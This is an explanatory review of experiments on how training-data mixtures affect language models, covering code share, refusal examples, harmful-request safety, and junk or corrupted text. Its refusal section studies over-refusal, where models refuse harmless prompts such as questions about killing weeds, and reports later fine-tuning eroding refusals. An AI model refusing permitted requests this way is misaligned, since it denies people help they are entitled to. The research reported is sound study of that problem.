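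The order of the data also matters. In another experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues compared three ways of training on 400 billion tokens. A model trained on an even mix of code and text throughout scored 3.2% higher on reasoning than a model trained only on text (these are relative changes, not percentage points). A model trained on pure code for the first half and on text with 10% code for the second scored 8.8% higher than the text-only model. Code made up 50% of the evenly mixed model's data and 55% of the code-first model's, so the share alone can't account for the difference. Models that finished on mostly text were much worse at writing code than the evenly mixed model. Models with 2.8 billion parameters followed the same pattern, with a larger trade-off between language and coding.

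The researchers also had another language model judge answers to 200 open-ended prompts. Two of the models trained with code beat the text-only model by 6.6 percentage points (wins minus losses). With 200 prompts, the margin of error on that difference can be as large as 14 points, so this result adds little evidence beyond the benchmark scores.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, looked for the best share of code without running a sweep. They collected the documented features of 92 open pretrained models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each of 12 benchmarks, they trained a set of decision trees to predict a model's score from features such as its size, number of training tokens and share of code. They then calculated how much the share of code changed each prediction. Above 20–25% code, predictions went up for coding and down for language tasks.

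Liu and colleagues conclude that a code share of 15–25% is a good compromise between language and coding. For language tasks alone, they put the best share at around 8%.

A regression like this is weaker evidence than a controlled sweep, because developers don't choose the share of code at random. The database includes models such as Codegen, which is built for programming. If these models do badly on language tasks, the reason could be the code or anything else that their developers did differently. Newer models may have both different shares of code and better filtering, and the regression can adjust only for documented features. Related models also share many design choices, so 92 models provide less information than 92 independent experiments. In addition, developers may not release models that turn out badly, so the sample could leave them out.

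What the regression offers instead is range. It covers models hundreds of times larger than those in the sweeps, which would be very expensive to train at six different doses. Liu and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for controlled experiments to test, and they ran a small test themselves. They trained four models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each and measured the loss (prediction error) on the correct answers:

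| Share of code | Lambada (last word of a passage) | Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | HumanEval (writing code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.406 | 3.944 | 1.533 |
| 20% | 3.419 | 3.989 | 1.350 |
| 25% | 3.426 | 3.966 | 1.331 |
| 30% | 3.426 | 3.967 | 1.331 |

Loss on the language tests was lowest at 10% code, while loss on the coding test fell steeply up to 20% and then leveled off. This is consistent with the regression, but 10% was the lowest share tested, so the runs can't show whether 8% is better than 3% or than no code at all. The differences on the language tests are also small enough that their order might change in a second set of runs.

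### Physical and social reasoning

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) combined code shares of 25%, 35% and 45% with three sources of web text to make nine mixtures. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on each mixture and measured how accuracy correlated with the share of code.

Larger models trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of physical common sense. The correlation was -0.77 for PIQA, a set of questions about everyday objects, and either -0.80 or -0.94 (the paper gives both figures) for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can tell how a description continues. The correlation was positive for SIQA, a test of social reasoning (0.51), BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions (0.35), and CommonsenseQA (0.24). Fan and colleagues suggest that code contains few descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract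 reasoning.

The drops in accuracy are better supported than the gains. With nine mixtures, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The negative correlations for PIQA and HellaSwag are significant, but the three positive ones are not. Correlation measures how consistently accuracy changed with the share of code, not how much it changed.

A more serious problem is that code wasn't the only thing that changed. As its share rose from 25% to 45%, the share of web text fell from 65% to 25%, and the share of curated text such as Wikipedia and research papers rose from 10% to 30%. In every mixture,

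web share = 115% - 2 × code share

curated share = code share - 15%

A score that correlates with one of these shares therefore also correlates with the other two, with the sign reversed for web text. HellaSwag scores may have fallen because the models saw less than half as much web text, and BoolQ scores may have risen because the models saw three times as much Wikipedia and similar material. Separating these explanations would take a fourth set of mixtures in which code replaced web text while the curated share stayed at 10%.

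Some results changed with model size. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the correlation with code was 0.12 in the smaller models and -0.68 in the larger ones. A developer who tested mixtures only on the smaller models would have expected code to make no difference. But with so few mixtures, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence for running pilots at several sizes.

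Fan and colleagues also checked whether differences between mixtures survive fine-tuning, which Petty and colleagues left to future work. They did on HellaSwag, where accuracy before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.99 at both model sizes, so a model that lost physical common sense because of its data mixture didn't regain it. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the correlation was close to zero in the smaller models and negative in the larger ones. How well side effects measured right after pretraining predict those in the fine-tuned model can therefore depend heavily on the test.

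### Code in fine-tuning

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, varied the share of code in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They built one set of 120,000 programming questions with answers in code and another of 120,000 general questions with answers in English. When they fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on different mixtures of these sets, more code generally improved performance on most tasks, and math scores were the most sensitive to the mixture.

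That looks more favorable to code than the pretraining results, possibly because these models had already learned language and facts from pretraining on far more text. Replacing English answers with code at this stage removes only a little of the text a model trains on overall, whereas a pretraining mixture with 90% code removes most of it.

The researchers also compared four versions of each of 14 models: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on code, one on English and one on an even mix of the two. The code or mixed version came first on 64% of language and general-knowledge tasks and on 86% of math and code-understanding tasks. By chance, one of these two would come first half of the time if all four versions were equally good, or two-thirds of the time if the version without fine-tuning never won. So the 86% is good evidence that code helps, at least with math and understanding code,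 but the 64% is not evidence that it helps with language.

"Code" also covers very different kinds of data. Waheed and colleagues damaged code examples in various ways before fine-tuning models on them. Changes to the structure, such as removing all the spaces and line breaks, generally did more harm than changes to the meaning, such as swapping in comments from other programs. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code on tasks other than writing code. Python tended to help most with language tasks, while languages such as Java and Rust tended to help most with math.

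*Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) sorted code by its complexity and found that fine-tuning on code of intermediate complexity improved reasoning the most. In pretraining, Aryabumi and colleagues got 9% better reasoning scores from high-quality synthetic code than from code collected from the web.

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) finds that pure code doesn't directly improve reasoning. With the total number of tokens fixed, more code led to worse performance on knowledge-intensive tasks and especially on mathematical reasoning. The gains in earlier work may have come partly from documents that combine code, explanations and math. Petty and colleagues left the comments in their code and speculate that descriptions paired with code may matter a lot. If so, two datasets with 25% code could have quite different side effects depending on how much explanation the code contains.

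### How an average can hide opposite effects

Two of the slopes that Petty and colleagues report for the fixed-total design almost cancel out. Accuracy on two-digit arithmetic has a slope of +9.5 points, and accuracy on the meaning of shared word parts has a slope of -9.3. The fitted lines predict these scores:

| Share of code | Two-digit arithmetic | Word parts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.3% | 36.4% | 28.4% |
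| 45% | 24.6% | 32.2% | 28.4% |
| 90% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 28.4% |

One skill improved by more than eight points and the other declined by about as much, so someone who plotted only the average would see a flat line and conclude that code makes no difference.

Petty and colleagues shuffled the code shares within each BigBench task and refitted the lines to see what slopes chance alone would produce. For multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-total design, the real slopes were significantly more spread out than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and their upper quartile was significantly higher (p = 0.006). The average slope did not differ significantly. They describe code as "on balance helpful", but this test supports only the narrower claim that code helped some tasks a great deal.

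An average can also hide a minority of tasks that go the other way, because tasks with large changes dominate it. In Fan and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, the average over seven common-sense tests had a correlation of -0.98 with the share of code, even though three of the tests had positive correlations.

The best share of code depends on how much each task counts. When the Lambada and HumanEval losses from Liu and colleagues are added with equal weight, 25% and 30% code tie for the lowest total. If Lambada counts five times as much as HumanEval, 20% is best, and 10% is best only if Lambada counts more than 14 times as much. A simple average is also a choice of weights. It counts every benchmark equally, so a suite with eleven reasoning tests and two knowledge tests will favor whatever share suits reasoning.

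## Refusal examples and needless refusals

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples that pair such requests with refusals. As the dose of these examples rises, the model usually answers fewer harmful requests, but it may also start to refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. This side effect is called over-refusal, false refusal or exaggerated safety. It needs its own dose curve, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly if only harmful requests were tested.

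### Two ways to refuse more harmful requests

Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a cutoff. Suppose also that harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones that look risky, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average score, harmless and harmful | Cutoff | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
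|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 0 and 2 | -1 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

Lowering the cutoff from 1 to 0 prevents 14 harmful answers per hundred requests and causes 34 needless refusals. Lowering it again causes another 34 needless refusals but prevents only 2 more harmful answers. In the last row, the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and both error rates are low. Extra refusal examples could either lower the cutoff or improve the model's ability to tell the requests apart, and both curves are needed to see which happened.

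Many studies merge the two rates into a single score. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests not answered and the share of harmless ones answered. A model that refuses everything scores zero. But a model that answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 25% of harmless ones scores 84 out of 100, the same as a model that answers 25% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones, and few developers would consider the two equally good.

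### Prompts that only look harmful

Ordinary test questions rarely reveal over-refusal, because few of them resemble a harmful request. Researchers therefore write borderline prompts, which are harmless but contain words or topics that are common in harmful ones. XSTest, a widely used set that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, used 50 safe prompts from an early version, ten of each type:

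- words with a second, harmless meaning ("shoot a photo")
- figures of speech ("kill time")
- violent verbs with a harmless target, such as weeds
- questions about discrimination against something that can't suffer it, such as why black olives are weaker than men
- nonsensical claims about real groups, such as why gay people can't time travel

The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. Some models apologize, warn about the risks and then answer anyway. Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) scored one model's answers to the safe XSTest prompts in several ways. A judge that accepted any attempt to help counted 81% as compliant, human raters 74%, and a strict judge that rejected any answer with a disclaimer 71%. The over-refusal rate for the same answers thus ranges from 19% to 29%. Each study uses the same judge for every dose, so the change in over-refusal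 across doses is more trustworthy than the rate at any one dose.

### The early sweeps

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first sweeps, which Meta ran for its Llama 2 chat models. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples constant and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples, so the safety share ranged from zero to about 10%. As that share rose, the average safety score improved a great deal and the average helpfulness score stayed the same.

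False refusals nevertheless became more common. At the full dose, the model refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, far too few to noticeably change an average. It refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of candy. An over-refusal rate therefore means little without a description of the prompts used to measure it.

Bianchi and colleagues used far less data, adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 20,000 general instructions. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each mixture, with safety examples making up 0.5% to 9% of the data. Harmfulness began to fall at 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. With 2,000, the model gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of the 50 XSTest prompts. This excess caution did not show up in general benchmarks. Accuracy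 on BoolQ, for example, stayed between 76.9% and 77.3% at every dose.

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They found an early hint that the wording of the examples matters as well as their number. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

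Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) found that models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than models with 70 billion to reach comparable safety. This may be because larger models are already better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so they need fewer examples to learn when to refuse.

Kim and Kim's results only partly fit this. After training on 256 short refusals, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered practically none of the requests in two harmful test sets, while the 8-billion version still answered 2–3%. But the larger model also answered fewer of the safe XSTest prompts, 38% compared with 48% for the smaller one. It seems to have had a lower threshold for refusing rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones.

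### More refusals or harmless look-alikes?

Li and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They fine-tuned copies on 600 to 1,800 safety examples, in steps of 200, and tested each on 2,000 harmful and 500 borderline prompts.

| Safety examples | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
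| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

The number of harmful prompts answered fell from 55 to 14, and most of the drop came before 1,000 examples. The rise in over-refusal from 11.4% to 12.2% is four prompts out of 500, which could easily be chance. Over this range, more safety data made the model safer without a clear increase in over-refusal. But the sweep has no doses below 600, so it can't show how much of the 11.4% came from the first few hundred examples.

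The same team then tested the remedy Bianchi and colleagues had in mind. One language model rewrote borderline prompts until a safety classifier flagged them, another checked that they were still harmless, and a third wrote helpful answers. Adding 1,200 of these prompts and answers to 1,200 safety examples cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%. The share of harmful prompts answered rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%, a difference of five prompts.

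Part of that improvement may come from familiarity, because the same procedure produced both the training examples and the 500 test prompts. Over-refusal was much higher on other tests. After training on the same kind of mixture with a learning rate ten times as high, the model refused 34.8% of the safe XSTest prompts.

A broader comparison separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its content. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on their own data and on two public datasets, TRIDENT-Edge, which has only harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, which also has harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives averages over six harmful and five borderline test sets.

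| Training data | Examples | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Own safety examples only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Own look-alikes only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Own data, half of each | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |

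Training on eight times as much TRIDENT-Edge data made very little difference. Training on a hundred times as much WildJailbreak data improved both rates, but training on 2,400 examples of the team's own mixture did slightly better on over-refusal and much better on safety.

The last three rows form a small fixed-total sweep, with safety shares of 100%, 0% and 50%. The even mixture did about ten points better on both measures than the midpoint between the extremes, which is what a simple trade-off between the two kinds of example would produce (about 15% of harmful prompts answered and 37% of harmless ones refused). The model may have learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by training on both together. Alternatively, each kind of example may already have most of its effect at 1,200 examples, so halving the number makes little difference.

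The results also fit the interpretation suggested earlier for backdoors, that a model learns how often each response follows a particular kind of prompt. In a dataset of only harmful requests, a refusal follows almost every risky-looking prompt, whether the dataset has 2,400 prompts or 19,000. Adding harmless look-alikes with helpful answers lowers that proportion.

### Bare refusals and explained ones

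The text of the refusal also matters. Kim and Kim started from a safety dataset in which most answers open with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then give a reason. They made three versions of each answer: the refusal alone, the reason alone, and the refusal followed by the reason. A reason-only answer to a question about blowing up a house says that doing so is illegal and could kill people, but not that the model declines to help.

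They mixed 256 to 2,048 of these examples with 1,024 general ones, so the safety share ranged from 20% to 67%. The table shows how many safe XSTest prompts Llama 3.1 8B answered after training on each mixture.

| Safety examples | Refusal only | Reason only | Refusal and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% | 35% |

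With bare refusals, the model answered at most 3% of harmful requests even at the lowest dose. Adding 1,792 more examples lowered that rate by about two percentage points, but it also lowered compliance on XSTest by 32 points. With reasons alone, an eightfold increase in the dose did not clearly change XSTest compliance.

Bare refusals did less harm than refusals with reasons at 256 examples, but more harm from 512 examples on. Researchers who tested only the lowest dose would have picked the worse format for a larger dataset.

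Llama's flat curve for reasons is not typical of the four models that Kim and Kim tested. This table combines the safe XSTest prompts with a second borderline set, OKTest, and gives the share of prompts answered at the lowest and highest doses:

| Model | Refusal only, 256 → 2,048 | Reason only, 256 → 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% → 18% | 65% → 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% → 43% | 76% → 66% |
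| Gemma 2 9B | 54% → 39% | 68% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% → 19% | 71% → 56% |

In all four models, the reasons-only version answered more harmless prompts than the bare-refusal version at every dose. In three of them, its compliance still fell by 9 to 15 points as the dose grew, and Mistral's fell nearly as much as it did with bare refusals.

Leaving out the refusal also made the models slightly less safe. The reasons-only versions of Mistral and Gemma answered 12% and 11% of one set of harmful requests at a dose of 512, falling to 4% at 2,048. The bare-refusal versions never answered more than 2%.

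### Why a stock phrase spreads to harmless prompts

Kim and Kim argue that a stock refusal teaches a model to react to surface features of a request, such as the word "kill", because the same refusal is the right answer to every harmful prompt. A reason for refusing has to fit the request, so producing one depends more on what the request means.

The strict judge could explain part of this result, because it counts any answer with an apology as a refusal, and a model trained on apologies may apologize before giving a good answer. It is unlikely to explain all of it. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", which contains no apology or disclaimer, in front of every reason, XSTest compliance dropped from 71% to 44%. A stock refusal in the same place lowered it to 39%. Rotating among 15 different refusals gave 55%, so the repetition seems to cause much of the drop.

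Length doesn't explain the difference between the formats, because a single sentence of reasoning gave 74% and was only slightly longer than the average bare refusal. Reasons that named the requested action did better (80%) than reasons that referred to "this kind of behavior" (66%).

In another test, Kim and Kim included the refusal only in the roughly 51 training answers to requests that contained one chosen word. They trained a separate model for each of "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word. For every word, the model trained to refuse on that word complied least often. If the choice of word made no difference, this would happen for all five words only about once in 3,000 tries.

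The effect varied by word. For "shoot", compliance fell from 88% to 72% in the model that had learned to refuse on that word and hardly changed in the other four models. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36% in the corresponding model, but it also fell to 42% in all the models that had learned to refuse on a different word, so only a small part of the drop was specific to "money".

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit from explanations. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The model refused 9.2% of the safe XSTest prompts after training on fixed refusals and 9.6% after training on explanations, a difference of one prompt.

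The disagreement could have several causes. The safety share was 10%, half the lowest share in Kim and Kim, and the judge didn't penalize disclaimers. The harmless instructions also came from the same collection as the harmful ones, so many may have touched on sensitive topics and served as look-alikes. If so, the format of a refusal matters mainly when the training data contain no such look-alikes to contrast with it.

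### A bend made of two answers

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe safety training for a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. An early version, trained on 1,539 refusals and only 200 general examples, refused all 16 harmful test prompts and half of the 34 harmless ones. After improving the mixture by trial and error, they ran a controlled scan that varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%. Every training set included 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to benign requests.

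| Share of general data | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Over-refusal falls from 32.4% to 5.9% and then doubles to 11.8%. Menezes and colleagues present this as a non-monotonic curve with its best range at 40–50%, but they add that the upturn could be noise.

The upturn from 50% to 60% is two extra refusals. If the true rate were the same at both doses, the second test would still show at least two more refusals about a quarter of the time. Menezes and colleagues take some encouragement from seeing the same pattern in both groups of harmless prompts, but each group had only one extra refusal. Each dose also had only one training run, and a second run at the same dose might differ by more than two refusals.

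The safety column is even less informative. A model that refuses 16 out of 16 harmful prompts could have a true failure rate of up to 17%, so the difference between 16 and 14 is almost no evidence that one model is safer. The recommendation of 40% over 50% also depends on one answer, because the 40% mixture would have ranked behind its neighbors if its model had answered one more harmful prompt.

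Reliably testing whether over-refusal doubles from 5.9% to 11.8% would take about 360 prompts at each dose. Menezes and colleagues used larger sets for the finished model, with 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. These were enough to show convincingly that it refuses more harmful requests than four other Portuguese models.

The fall from 11 refusals to 2, by contrast, is larger than chance would usually produce. The number of refusals in training stayed at 1,539 while their share fell from 76% to 42%, so over-refusal doesn't depend only on the number of refusals in the training data. But the scan, like any additive design, can't separate the effect of the share from that of the extra training.

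### Refusals that survive later fine-tuning

Many models are fine-tuned again after their safety training, often by customers to adapt them to a task. Even harmless data can then make a model refuse harmful requests less often. The best safety dose for a model on release may therefore differ from the best dose for a model that others will modify. Measuring this requires a third curve that shows how many harmful requests the model answers after the later training.

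Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety examples by mixing 1,000 explained refusals with 9,000, 4,000, 1,000 or 250 harmless instructions, for shares of 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%. They tested Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B right after this training and again after further fine-tuning on harmless data. A larger share of refusals improved safety at both points, and made more difference after the further fine-tuning. At very high shares, safety before the further fine-tuning stopped improving and the models became less useful on ordinary tasks.

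Part of the difference may come from the scale. A judge rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5. At a 10% share, Mistral averaged 1.39 right after safety training, so it could improve by at most 0.39. After 10,000 harmless examples it averaged 3.67, so it could improve by up to 2.67. Qwen averaged 2.05 right after safety training, so it could improve by up to 1.05 then and about twice as much later.

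Zhang and colleagues kept the number of refusals constant and raised their share by removing harmless instructions, so the models trained for less time and saw less ordinary data. A developer who raised the share by adding refusals might get a different result. Kim and Kim's evidence suggests this could make over-refusal worse, at least if the new refusals were bare ones.

Harmfulness also varied with the amount of later fine-tuning. As the number of harmless examples increased from 1,000 to 10,000, harmfulness rose slowly at first, fastest in the middle of the range, and then leveled off. A durability test that uses only a small amount of later data could therefore make a model's refusals look much more stable than they are.

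Zhang and colleagues think stock refusals are fragile because they are unlike the rest of what a model writes. In their tests, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. The gradient, which determines how the weights change, was eight times as large for a fixed refusal as for an explanation tailored to the request. A response learned through large, specific changes may also be easy to overwrite.

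The comparison of the two formats covered three models at a 10% safety share. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Training answers | After safety training | After 10,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B | fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
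| Mistral 7B | explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |

The models that trained on explanations ended up safer in every case, but they also started out safer. The increase was clearly smaller only for Llama, at 26 points instead of 38. For Mistral it was about 60 points with either format, and for Qwen it was slightly larger with explanations. When Zhang and colleagues continued training the Llama models on math problems instead, the refusal rate fell from 61% to 16% with fixed refusals and from 68% to 34% with explanations, so the advantage of explanations for Llama wasn't limited to one kind of later data.

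Even with explanations, all three models gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful requests after the later fine-tuning. Writing better refusals reduced the damage, but anyone who fine-tunes such a model would still need to measure its refusals again.

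## How junk and corrupted text degrade a model

Some training data make a model worse in general without teaching it any one behavior. The dose curve then tracks overall ability, such as how well the model reasons or predicts ordinary text. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used posts from Twitter/X to test whether trivial online content harms language models. "Brain rot" is a popular name for the mental decline that people blame on too much of this content.

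### Two definitions of a junk post

They started with four finished models: Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Copies of each trained further on 1.22 million tokens of posts, of which 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% were junk. Every copy then trained on 5,000 general instructions with answers, because training on raw posts had weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. This is a fixed-total design, and the researchers ran it with two definitions of junk:

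- By engagement, a junk post has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. A control post has more than 100 tokens and no reactions at all.
- By quality, a junk post contains things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about a perfect life, and a control post is accurate and thoughtful. GPT-4o-mini did the sorting, and its labels matched those of human raters 76% of the time.

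Only 1.3% of the posts in the collection had more than 100 tokens, so the control posts in the first definition are as unusual as the junk. The dose curve therefore compares two extremes and doesn't show how typical posts affect a model.

### Which curves are monotonic

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. In the reasoning test, the model answers grade-school science questions step by step. In the long-context test, it has to find and combine details scattered through a text of about 4,000 tokens. For the safety score, GPT-4o rated how dangerous the model's answers to harmful requests were, so a higher score is worse. The psychopathy score comes from multiple-choice questions about what to do in various situations.

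| Test | Junk defined by | No posts | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | engagement | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Reasoning | quality | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Long context | engagement | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Long context | quality | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.2 |
| Safety risk | engagement | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
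| Psychopathy | engagement | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

When junk was defined by engagement, the reasoning and long-context scores never rose as the junk share increased in three of the four models. Five scores unrelated to the dose would fall in this order only once in 120 tries, so six such curves are good evidence of a real dose effect. In the fourth model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, the reasoning score hardly changed until the junk share reached 100%. When junk was defined by quality, only three of the eight curves for these two abilities were monotonic, and most of the changes were small.

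The safety results are much less regular. Xing and colleagues used two sets of harmful requests, which gives eight curves for the engagement definition. None of the curves is monotonic. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the risk score on one set rose from 43.2 with no junk to 61.0 at 80% junk, then fell to 44.4 at 100%.

The evidence that junk gives models "dark traits" comes mostly from Llama. Its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on control posts alone. The score was somewhat lower at 50% junk, then rose sharply at higher shares. In the smallest Qwen model, the score rose steadily, but only from 4.4 to 12.2. In the other two models, it never exceeded 3 after training on posts chosen by engagement.

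The monotonic curves also differ in shape. Reducing the junk share from 100% to 50% cut Llama's loss in reasoning by about four-fifths (from 14.9 points to 2.8) but its loss on long texts by only about half (from 18.7 to 9.7). When junk was defined by quality, Llama lost little on either test as long as a fifth of the posts were good. A second set of results for what appears to be the same setup gives a long-text score of 85.2 at 50% junk instead of 80.0, so a gap of a few points between neighboring doses may be noise.

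### Junk posts or just posts?

Two further comparisons help separate the effect of junk from the effect of any additional training. Xing and colleagues trained Llama on the same amount of C4 web text and on randomly chosen posts:

| Training text | Reasoning | Long context | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long posts with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
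| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Fewer than 3% of the posts in the collection had more than 500 reactions, yet random posts lowered the long-context score almost as much as junk did. Most of that dose curve is therefore due to how unusual the long posts are. Training on short texts would plausibly weaken a model's ability to handle long ones.

On reasoning, random posts did no more harm than C4, while short, popular posts lowered the model's score by another nine to ten points. Popularity seems to matter, since choosing posts by popularity alone produced a 16.6-point gap between junk and control, compared with 10.0 points for length alone. But the junk posts were also angrier and more negative than the controls, and the experiment can't separate the effect of popularity from that of tone.

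Much of the loss in reasoning seems to come from the model answering too briefly. The model trained only on junk got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and in three-quarters of those it gave no reasoning before its answer. On a version of the test in which models aren't asked to write out their reasoning, the gap between junk and control was only 4.6 points.

More passes over the junk made little difference. The long-context gap between the 0% and 100% doses was 19 points after one pass and still 19 after three. Learning rate had a much larger effect. When Xing and colleagues cut it to a tenth, the gap shrank to 4 points, though the model also learned less from the posts.

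### How far clean data repaired the damage

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model that had trained only on short, popular posts. They fine-tuned it on up to 50,000 general instructions, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. In other attempts, they trained it on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 or 1.2 million tokens of control posts before fine-tuning it on the usual instructions. The general instructions helped more than either kind of plain text.

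None of the treatments brought the model back to its original level. The best repaired models still trailed it by 17.3 points on reasoning (down from 20.0 before treatment), 9 points on long texts (down from 22.9) and 17.4 points on safety (down from 27.4). The repair closed about an eighth of the gap in reasoning, three-fifths on long texts and a little over a third in safety.

Xing and colleagues' conclusion that the damage is deeply internalized may be too strong, because the clean data themselves lower some scores. Training on C4 cut the reasoning score of an undamaged Llama by more than ten points, so it can't be expected to restore a damaged one to 77.2. A fairer target would be the score of an undamaged model after the same 50,000 instructions.

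The researchers also tested whether the damaged model could still reason if its mistakes were pointed out. When it criticized its own answers, it made even more errors. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. But GPT-4o-mini's comments included corrections of facts and logic, so the improvement doesn't show that the damaged model had kept its full ability.

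### Four ways to corrupt an answer

In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) used text that is more clearly wrong than junk posts, which are at least ordinary language. They fine-tuned 23 small models (270 million to 4 billion parameters) on 11,265 questions and corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers. They reversed an answer's letters, reversed its words, replaced it with the answer to another question (irrelevant), or replaced it with one that follows the requested format but contradicts the correct answer (counterfactual). A counterfactual list of the three largest countries, for example, names Vatican City, Monaco and San Marino.

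All 23 models received the two reversals, but only the 12 that had already learned to follow instructions received the other two corruptions. Another language model judged whether each test answer showed the corruption, was correct and was grammatical. The table gives averages across models.

| Corruption | Answers that show it | Correct answers | Grammatical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters reversed | nearly 100% from a 25% dose on | near 0% from a 25% dose on | below 20% from a 25% dose on |
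| Words reversed | nearly 100% from a 25% dose on | about 45% at a 25% dose, then fewer | below 20% from a 25% dose on |
| Counterfactual | level off at about 70% | about 25% even at high doses | nearly 100% throughout |
| Irrelevant | rise gradually, near 100% only at a full dose | fall from about 80% to 0% | nearly 100% throughout |

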